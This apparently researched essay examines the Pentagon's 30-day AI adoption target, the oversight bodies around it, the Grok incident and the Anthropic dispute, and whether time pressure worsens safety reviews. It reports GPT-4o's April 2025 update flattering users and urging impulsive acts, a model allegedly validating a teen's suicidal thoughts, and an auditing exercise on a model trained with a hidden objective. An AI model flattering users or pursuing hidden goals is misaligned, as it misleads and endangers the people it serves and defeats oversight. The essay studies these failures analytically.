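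Hegseth also writes that the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a model reliably does what its developers and users intend. He may have meant agreement between offices, since the phrase comes in a passage about how fast the department learns. Either way, he gives no evidence for the comparison, and he applies it equally to tools for drafting letters and tools for the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. He is probably right about letters, because the writer can quickly correct a mistake.

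In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) confirmed the push for rapid adoption but included more on safety. It orders agencies to give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay" and to close the gap between what those staff and the public can use. It also requires "rigorous" testing, calls for an AI test range, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard test methods.

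### From public release to a classified network

If a lab releases a new model to the public on 1 March, the department must deploy it by 31 March to meet the target.

A new vendor needs a security clearance before it can support classified projects. Anthropic waited 18 months for its clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The cloud service that hosts the model also needs approval for a particular "Impact Level". Level 5 is the highest for sensitive but unclassified data, and Level 6 covers data classified as Secret.

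The lab may then prepare a special version. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes models that Anthropic built for people who work in classified environments. Before anyone uses a new Claude model in operations, cloud providers and the department test its security and evaluate it independently. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic answers questions but does not supervise the tests.

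A Claude model on a government network does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot update it remotely. Each new version replaces the old one completely, so testers have to repeat their work.

| Step | Who does it | Must it fit into the 30 days? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security clearance for the company | The department | No, if the company already has one |
| Contract and terms of use | The department and the lab | No, if the contract covers new models |
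| Version for government users | The lab | Only what the lab has not finished before the release |
| Transfer to the classified network | The cloud provider | Yes, unless it receives an early copy |
| Security tests and evaluation | Cloud providers and the department | Yes, unless testers start early |
| Acceptance of the remaining risk | A designated official | Yes |
| Connection to military software, training of users | Contractors and military units | Yes, if "deployed" means ready for real missions |

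In a made-up example, if the transfer takes five days, the official's decision three, and connection and training seven, 15 of the 30 days are left for testing and fixing whatever the testers find. The European standard of 20 business days for testing is 28 calendar days, which would leave two days for everything else.

The department can start before the public release if the lab grants early access under the voluntary framework. But the framework's classified tests measure what a model can do in a cyberattack, so they are little help in judging whether it summarises an intelligence report correctly.

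### Has the department met the target?

The department does not appear to have published the figures that would settle this. The closest evidence comes from GenAI.mil, a secure website that offers commercial models to the department's three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later, on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In June, ChatGPT was still due to launch in "early July" (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*).

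This delay isn't a fair test of the target, because adding a vendor takes more work than updating a model from an existing one. If ChatGPT launched there with GPT-5.6, the model had already been on general release for 53 days, since 9 July. Three days after the launch, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which started a new 30-day period.

Users of classified systems may get updates sooner. Michael said in September that military users had already seen newer versions of ChatGPT, though he did not say how long after the public release.

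The delay also suggests that the memo did not simply abolish testing. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT came to the site after "months of security testing", so the department seems to have missed its own promised date instead of skipping those checks, at least for this product.

### Office work, intelligence and weapons

By July, GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Much of the work is routine. Staff can use ChatGPT for planning documents, logistics and travel forms. Some officials have boasted of using AI to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). If nobody checks those reports, any mistakes will reach Congress, which oversees the Pentagon.

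| Use | Example | What a mistake can do | Main safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | Travel forms, policy drafts | Waste time or misinform a reader | Approval of the network's security; the user's own checks |
| Intelligence and planning | Summaries of reports, lists of possible targets | Mislead the person who decides on an attack | Tests before operational use; the commander's judgement and legal duties |
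| Weapons that choose targets | A drone that attacks without further orders | Kill the wrong people directly | The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons |

Intelligence and planning are the hardest uses to regulate. A language model might summarise 500 reports on a building and leave out the one that says its military occupants have moved away, and an officer might then approve an attack on it. The system would not be an autonomous weapon, because the officer made the decision, but the model would have determined what the officer knew.

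Palantir's Maven Smart System belongs in this group. It combines images and other intelligence and helps staff find and manage targets. The department can use a language model in it for jobs as different as answering questions about a document and suggesting what to attack. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close a model is to a decision to kill just from knowing that it runs in Maven.

### The independent checks that remain

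In January 2023, the Biden administration revised Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. According to the department, the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires rigorous checks of hardware and software. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. The deputy secretary can waive the senior officials' review in cases of urgent military need, but not the required legal review.

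The directive covers only weapons, so it leaves out most uses of language models. The Department of Defense also excludes autonomous cyber tools, although some frontier models are now very good at cyberattacks. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

Trump's June memorandum gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and requires a review every year after that because AI changes so quickly. The department does not appear to have published the update by early December.

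Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not want the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. The office oversees tests under realistic conditions and reports to Congress and the secretary of defense. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 94 staff plus contractors to 46 people. He argued that some of its work was redundant, and he expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. The services still run their own tests, but fewer outsiders can now question the results. The cut came as the Defense Department was starting to buy frontier models.

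Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, usually review a deployment after it has begun. GAO found in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. GAO can recommend changes but cannot block a deployment. The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate from inside the department, but Trump dismissed the inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

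Even a fully staffed oversight office would struggle to keep up if models were replaced monthly. The inspector general at Veterans Affairs reported on the rushed contract reviews 19 months after they happened. If the Pentagon replaced its models only every two months, it would have done so nine times before a report that slow came out.

Congress could turn parts of the directive into law and define human judgement more precisely, under a proposal described in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, which would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Senator Elizabeth Warren has also demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

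Allied forces use similarly broad language. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, lists Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies how long a commander should spend checking a model's suggestion.

### Grok

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said that a change to Grok's instructions, live for about 16 hours, had made it copy the tone of extremist posts. On 14 July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Google and Anthropic. It had signed one with OpenAI in June.

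The timing may make the decision look worse than it was. Officials must have begun negotiating before the incident, and the contracts were for developing military uses, so they did not give every soldier immediate access to Grok. But the department did not publicly explain how it had taken the failure into account. In September 2025 Warren asked Hegseth how xAI had won the contract and what safeguards applied.

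On 12 January 2026 Hegseth announced that Grok would be available on the department's networks, including classified ones. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* noted that Grok had by then produced sexually explicit images of children. Grok reached GenAI.mil in August, after clearing Impact Level 5. That approval covers data protection, so a chatbot could pass it and still give an officer badly biased advice.

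The January memo addresses bias by rejecting models with "ideological 'tuning'" and giving CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. No published result appears to show how Grok or any other model performed on them.

In July 2025, a small change to Grok's instructions transformed the chatbot's public behaviour within a day. The military version presumably has different instructions and does not post on X, so the same failure may never happen there. Testers still need to check the instructions as well as the model, and to recheck both after every update.

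### The dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing deploying Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for permission to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's January memo then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days.

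Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. He offered to help the department move to another vendor if it could not accept the limits.

The department replied that Congress and the president decide how the armed forces may act, and that a supplier must not add its own rules. Michael wrote that Anthropic had wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later said that its leaders had stated at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* sums up the more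 general argument that a vendor that can withhold or limit an important technology puts operations at risk even if it intends no sabotage.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would label the company a "supply chain risk", and the department formally did so in early March under two laws meant to protect government technology from threats such as sabotage.

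The two courts that reviewed the label disagreed. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. The judge accepted that the department could choose any vendor. But she found that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or change or shut down a deployed model, so it had no means of sabotage during an operation. A day after the formal decision, Michael had written to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

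On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the second law by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, partly because built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. One of those judges had called Claude "a fundamental black box" at an earlier hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, though other labs' models are just as opaque. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November.

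The government has a much stronger case for switching vendors than for the penalty. An army can reasonably refuse a tool that comes with conditions, but that doesn't show that the company is a danger to the supply chain, especially when other parts of the government still want its products. The National Security Agency kept using Claude Mythos, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*.

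The penalty was also hasty. Hegseth announced it on 27 February, but the risk assessment supporting it is dated 2 March. The department conceded in the California case that it had made procedural errors, though the appeals court, applying a different law, found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Hegseth's own deadline and a public quarrel explain the haste better than the pace of AI progress does.

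The department chose control over speed when the two conflicted. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but it was never added to GenAI.mil, and staff had to spend months replacing it on classified systems. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of that work was complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also called relying on one model a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading lab may change every month. Such fast change is a good reason to use several vendors.

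AI progress affects how long Anthropic's limits on using Claude for weapons control and mass surveillance should last. If the objection to Claude controlling weapons is that it is unreliable, better models could one day remove that objection. But more capable models would make the problem of mass surveillance worse.

### What is known about use in war

The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the appeals court as writing that the department began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024. In April 2026 the court refused to suspend the designation, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. The operation that the Anthropic executive asked about was also real, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in it. But the California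 judge's account of that episode does not describe what Claude did. The public record therefore shows that the armed forces used a frontier model in connection with military operations in 2026, but not that the model chose a target or caused a particular death.

Officials have been more specific about an earlier kind of AI. In February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the command responsible, told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped find targets, and that people checked its suggestions. She also said, of an exercise, that software recommending weapons and the order of attack often did worse than people.

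When a strike goes wrong, the fact that the headquarters used AI does not mean that AI caused the mistake. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had located the wrong building and their databases still listed the embassy at an old address. People made that error using bad data, and a modern language model given the same data could have repeated it. In March 2003 the machine made the first mistake, when an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, failed to catch the error, and fired, killing both airmen.

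To separate these causes, investigators need to know what data the model received, what it answered, who approved the action and how long that person had to decide. They also need the exact version of the model that was used. If the department replaces its models every few weeks without keeping the old ones, nobody can repeat the test that would show whether the model was at fault.

### The case for speed

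Outdated tools waste staff time, which accident reports rarely record. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. Even a much smaller difference would free a great deal of time across more than a million users. If staff find official tools useless, some may also put sensitive work into public ones.

Armed forces at war can also suffer more directly from delay. In Ukraine, both armies have had to change their drones' software and radio links within weeks, because each keeps finding ways to counter the other's. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the Pentagon created the command because its purchasing system could not keep up with technological change.

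China is another reason for the department to hurry. Hegseth's memo was partly a response to China's rapid military build-up, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* cites a New York Times report that autonomous drones at a Chinese parade alarmed the Pentagon, which concluded it was behind. By October 2025, Reuters had found about a dozen tenders issued by the Chinese armed forces that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models. The state arms company Norinco had also presented a military vehicle that used a DeepSeek model.

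This evidence shows that China is trying to adopt AI, but not how well its systems work. Parades and tenders can exaggerate a rival's strength, as boasts about missiles did in the 1950s. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University found in 2024 that many Chinese defence experts doubted whether their forces could trust AI in combat, and some thought China lagged behind the United States. Hegseth wrote in his memo that America is ahead and must extend its lead. Both countries could be right to worry, since one may lead in drones and the other in frontier models.

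Newer models can also be safer. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was better at refusing to help with cyberattacks. If an army keeps using an old model for a year, an enemy has that long to study its known weaknesses.

### The case against a 30-day rule

A new model can also be worse in some ways than the one it replaces, as OpenAI found before the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. If a lab missed such a fault, the military would have 30 days to find it and could spend only part of that time testing.

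Outsiders also find many of a model's faults in the first weeks after its release. A department that waits three months can learn from millions of other users' mistakes with almost no effort or expense. But public users do not identify tanks or plan air defences, so the military would still need its own tests.

The 30-day rule also would not fix some of the delays staff complain about. The official who lost four hours could not connect GenAI.mil to an inbox or build agents with it, and a newer model behind the same web page would not have changed that.

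Haste could also deepen the department's dependence on a few companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, describes the government as a major customer for technology that it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". If the department does less of its own testing, it has to rely more on what the seller reports. The civil liberties group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the June memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

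Better preparation could make fast adoption less dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the department continuously use shared sets of test tasks to compare models and find their weaknesses. Evaluators could then run routine tests within days of a release and spend the rest of the month on new risks. They would have to keep the tasks secret and change them regularly.

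The 30-day target is easiest to defend for office work, where mistakes usually do little harm and someone can switch back to the old model. For targeting, another month of testing reduces capability only slightly and could prevent deaths. The memo already calls for systems whose parts the department can replace separately. With that design, a logistics office could have the new model in April while a targeting team kept the old one until the testers finished.

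## Whether time pressure leads to worse decisions

The case for giving a targeting team another month with a new model depends on the assumption that testers would use the time to find faults they would otherwise miss. Most warnings about haste in AI depend on the same assumption, but it is only one step in the causal claim that time pressure leads to worse decisions.

### Four links from belief to harm

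The full claim is that believing AI progress is rapid puts decision-makers under pressure, which shortens their review, so they miss faults that then hurt someone. Each of these steps needs its own evidence, and for each there is weaker evidence that is easy to accept instead.

| Link | What would show it | What can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief creates pressure | People who hear that a rival is close want to move sooner than similar people who don't | A politician who already opposes a rule cites the race as a reason |
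| Pressure shortens review | A lab's original schedule and the reason for each change | A review that was short because the model was a small update |
| Shorter review misses faults | Reviewers with less time find fewer faults in comparable products | Difficult products that take longer to review and have more faults anyway |
| Missed faults cause harm | Injuries or losses that a fix before release would have prevented | Harm that followed the release but had another cause |

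Even if time pressure does lead to worse decisions, the effect may be hard to detect. Suppose half of the reviews done under pressure are shortened, shortening a review raises the chance of missing a serious fault by 10 percentage points, and a fifth of those missed faults hurt someone. Pressure then adds one harmful release for every 100 reviewed under pressure (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2). That increase could be serious if the harm is catastrophic, but it would not be noticeable in a dozen launches.

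Case reports can't settle whether time pressure leads to worse decisions, because people mostly investigate launches that go wrong. The FDA's Elsa and xAI's Grok both attracted attention because they failed. If labs released 80 models after a short review and 20 after a long one, and 5% of each group failed, four failures would follow short reviews and one would follow a long review. Someone who collected only the failures would find that 80% of them followed a short review, even though the failure rate was the same for both.

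Models also become more capable and gain users while reviews change. A newer model can do more damage than an older one even if both were reviewed equally well. Nobody can see what would have happened if a lab had released the same model after a longer review.

### Does talk of a race change what people want?

Politicians often cite foreign rivals as a reason to move fast. President Trump did so when he cancelled the signing of his AI order in May 2026, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects opponents of regulation to use the same argument against any stronger rules. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz called on America to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations", as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). But someone who already dislikes regulation has reason to say this even if they feel no time pressure. To test whether believing a rival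 is close actually makes people less cautious, researchers would have to tell a random half of a group that one is, then compare how much caution each half wants.

An experiment in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from January 2019, came fairly close to testing this question. The research centre asked Americans whether their country should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. Some people first read a short news article that either urged heavy investment to stay ahead or warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. There were two versions of the warning, one quoting Elon Musk and the other Stephen Hawking.

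The articles mostly had little effect, but the Musk version reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The Hawking version gave the same warning without a clear effect, so the Musk result may be due to the messenger, the wording or chance. The call to stay ahead of China did not noticeably raise support for investment. This is only weak evidence against the first link, because GovAI told everyone, including those who read no article, that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment also compared the effects of different messages about a race, which is different from comparing people who believed in a race with people who didn't.

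Later experiments addressed different questions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concerns whether people prefer AI rules that promote safety or innovation, and none of its main hypotheses is about belief in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han's online game could not isolate the effect of competition because every player had a rival. Players who began with an Unsafe move tended to choose Unsafe more often later, so habit or temperament may matter as well as competition.

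Polls suggest that Americans can want both leadership in AI and caution. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 43% said extremely or very important and 22% said not too or not at all important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* also reports that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race. Yet Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters chose stricter safety rules when they had to pick between safety and staying ahead of China. However, poll respondents don't face the consequences of their answers, and voters don't decide when AI systems are launched.

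### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Most of the evidence that pressure shortens reviews comes from anonymous testers. OpenAI has published an unusually full account of one failure, which bears on whether shorter reviews lead to worse decisions.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how this had happened.

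OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks:

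- Automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour generally looked good.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered help for malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
- In a trial, a small number of ordinary users seemed to like the new version.
- Expert testers spent a lot of time talking to the model. Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

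None of the tests OpenAI required for a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The update's test results were good, but testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

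OpenAI then promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the user metrics look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let users opt in to early trials of some updates. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

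### Would more time have helped?

Another two weeks of the same tests would probably not have led OpenAI to stop the update. The problem was that users liked it, and a bigger trial would only have measured more precisely how much. OpenAI would have needed to use the time differently, for example by turning its research on emotional reliance into a test.

OpenAI might have stopped the launch, without needing more time, if it had given more weight to its expert testers. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thinks the company's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the user trial over those testers.

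Lack of time can be one reason a lab gives testers' warnings too little weight. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about eight of those and 18 of the 90 sound ones. Only eight of their 26 warnings, or 31%, are right, and it is easier to tell which ones in hindsight. If the lab blocks all 26 updates, it loses 18 good ones, and if it ignores the warnings, eight faulty ones get through. A sensible lab would spend a few days investigating each warning, but a team in a hurry is less likely to do so.

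OpenAI did not cite a deadline or a rival as a reason for its decision. The update came two weeks after the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days with OpenAI's models, but that report was mainly about o3. The decision wasn't clearly hasty, because OpenAI ran its normal tests and had a reason, though not a good one, for overruling the testers. The case is better evidence that a review can miss a fault it isn't designed to find than evidence that time pressure made the review worse.

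It also provides little evidence about the fourth link. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour raises mental health concerns but did not report how many people, if any, the update harmed.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that the company moved up the launch of the original GPT-4o to beat Google, and so squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week and released a model that validated their son's suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death.

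The tests that OpenAI is known to have completed in a week looked for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as helping to make biological weapons. Running them for longer would not have shown how the model behaved over months of conversation with a distressed teenager. The parents' case on the third link would be stronger if OpenAI had planned tests of such conversations and dropped them to save time.

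### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Medicine offers better data, because regulators decide on hundreds of drugs and record many of the problems that appear later. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees for reviewing their applications. In return, the agency promised to meet deadlines for at least nine in ten reviews. The deadline was six months for drugs that might offer a major improvement and 12 months, later reduced to 10, for others.

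In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the New England Journal of Medicine that compared drugs approved shortly before the deadline with drugs approved at other times. Of the drugs approved near the deadline, 14% later received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of the rest.

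The FDA pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said the agency had missed many too. In the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved soon before their deadlines had serious problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*.

Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs. A simple 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap runs from about 2 to 18 points, so the true difference could be slight or very large. A disagreement over how to classify a few drugs therefore matters a great deal.

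*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) showed that deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's decisions. Among high-priority drugs still under review, the approval rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell by a factor of nearly twelve by the eighth. This peak did not exist before the deadlines.

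Carpenter and colleagues then examined the later safety record of 337 drugs, allowing for the disease each drug treats, its novelty and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. If 5% of other drugs got a new warning, about 15% of drugs approved just before a deadline would. The researchers suspect that officials have too little time at the end of a review to work out the label and the plans for managing risks.

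In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that this work contained clear errors and ignored obvious alternative explanations. After correcting the data and adding more controls, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's 2008 letter criticising the first study, so both sides were defending earlier positions. The rush of approvals before deadlines is well established, but its effect on safety is still disputed.

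Drugs approved near a deadline may differ from the others, which makes the effect of time pressure hard to isolate. If reviewers approve the straightforward drugs early, the harder ones will be left until the end, and these might have more problems even after an unhurried review.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) avoid part of this difficulty in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* by looking at when in the year regulators approve drugs. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea gave 18.64% of their approvals in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. American approvals also rise in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian ones before Lunar New Year. They conclude that regulators hurry to finish pending work, even though nobody formally judges them on their output at the end of the year.

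Cohen and colleagues found that drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of harmful side effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The December drugs were no more novel than the others. Drugs that were due for a decision in December did not have more reports, so companies don't seem to be timing their weaker applications to arrive before the holidays. But the researchers did not observe how long reviewers worked on each drug, so they had to infer that the reviews were rushed.

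The study also estimated the number of deaths. The United States and the European Union approve about 77 drugs each December, and drugs approved in other months average about 1,200 reports each. An extra 20% for the December drugs would add roughly 18,500 reports. About 7.6% of those, or 1,400, would involve a death. Under other assumptions, the estimate was as high as 9,000 deaths a year. These figures are rough because a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the death, and they leave out any lives the drugs saved.

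### Patent examiners with fewer hours

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) measured the time allotted to American patent examiners, who get 10 to 15% less time per application with each promotion. For applications about artificial intelligence, the allotment falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade in the study to 23.4 hours at the highest.

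The study followed nearly 9,000 examiners through more than a million decisions and compared each examiner's record before and after promotion. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners don't get easier ones.

As patent examiners' time per application roughly halved, the share of applications they granted rose by 10 to 19 percentage points, against an average of 68% across the whole study. The higher figure compares examiners by job grade alone, and the lower one also accounts for years of experience. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and rejected fewer applications for obviousness, which takes especially long to prove. The extra patents seem to have been weaker, because inventors were less likely to win patents for the same inventions in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application.

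Promotions also change other things, but these explain the results less well. Grant rates jumped after a promotion and then tended to fall while an examiner stayed at the same grade, so growing experience or laziness is an unlikely cause. Pay rises within a grade did not increase grant rates. The top promotions also bring less supervision, but grant rates had already risen at lower grades, where supervision stayed the same.

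This supports the third link much more strongly than the drug studies do. It doesn't support the fourth, because Frakes and Wasserman did not measure how much damage the weaker patents did.

### What carries over to AI

Patent examiners with less time approved more applications, rather than just making more mistakes in both directions, because American law requires them to grant a patent unless they can explain why the application fails. Labs should therefore consider who has the burden of proof. If testers must show that a model is dangerous to stop its release, less time will tend to lead to more releases. If the lab must show that the model is safe, as in Google's safety cases, less time should lead to more delays, provided the reviewers keep to their standard. OpenAI's flattering update is an example of the first arrangement, since testers had only a vague feeling that something was wrong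 and the launch went ahead.

The size of the effect is much harder to transfer from examiners to AI labs. An examiner with half the time can read only about half as much, but a lab can automate its routine tests. Shorter reviews should therefore mainly harm open-ended exploration by people, which produced a warning about GPT-4o.

Unlike drug and patent officials, a lab's safety staff work for the company whose product they review, and its chief executive can overrule them, so the same deadline might affect them more. But a lab can usually move a date it has set for itself, while the FDA risked losing fee income if it missed too many deadlines.

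Some mistakes are also easier to reverse than others. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, whereas a wrongly granted patent can last for years. A lab that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw the model.

### Measuring the effect in AI

To test the third and fourth links directly, researchers would need a record of every release, including the ones that went well, with how long the review took, how much the model had changed, how many people used it and what went wrong. Parts of this dataset exist. The list of testing times compiled by miclchen covers only some outside testers, not the labs' full review windows. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lacks the successful releases needed for comparison.

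There may also be too few frontier models to detect a difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting one as large as in the drug data (5% versus 15%), researchers would need about 140 releases with short reviews and another 140 with long ones. By the time the labs had released that many, both the models and the tests would have changed. There are more small updates, but results from them might not apply to a new generation of models.

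Researchers could get an answer sooner with an experiment that plants known faults in several models and gives some teams three days to find them and others 15. In a similar exercise in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed, so the exercise showed more about the value of access than of time. Varying the time would at least show how quickly the chance of finding a fault rises, which anyone calculating the best testing time needs to know.

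### When speed does little harm, or some good

Most rushed decisions turn out well enough. Even in Carpenter's corrected data, 85% of the drugs approved near a deadline had no black box warning or safety withdrawal. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year and described withdrawing only one. These outcomes don't show that the reviews were adequate, because even a low chance of disaster can be too high.

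Some faults are also so rare that no realistic review would find them by chance. If a fault affects a fraction p of users, the chance that a trial with n users reveals at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A trial with 10,000 people has only about a 10% chance of revealing a fault that affects one user in 100,000. The lab would need about 300,000 people for a 95% chance. Among 500 million users, the same fault would affect about 5,000.

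A lab can reduce this problem by releasing a model in stages. If it starts with 1% of those users, or 5 million people, about 50 will encounter the fault, and the lab can stop the release before the other 4,950 do. This works only if someone recognises the fault and reports it. Flattery is easy to miss because people enjoy it. A staged release also doesn't protect against a fault that could cause a disaster the first time it appears.

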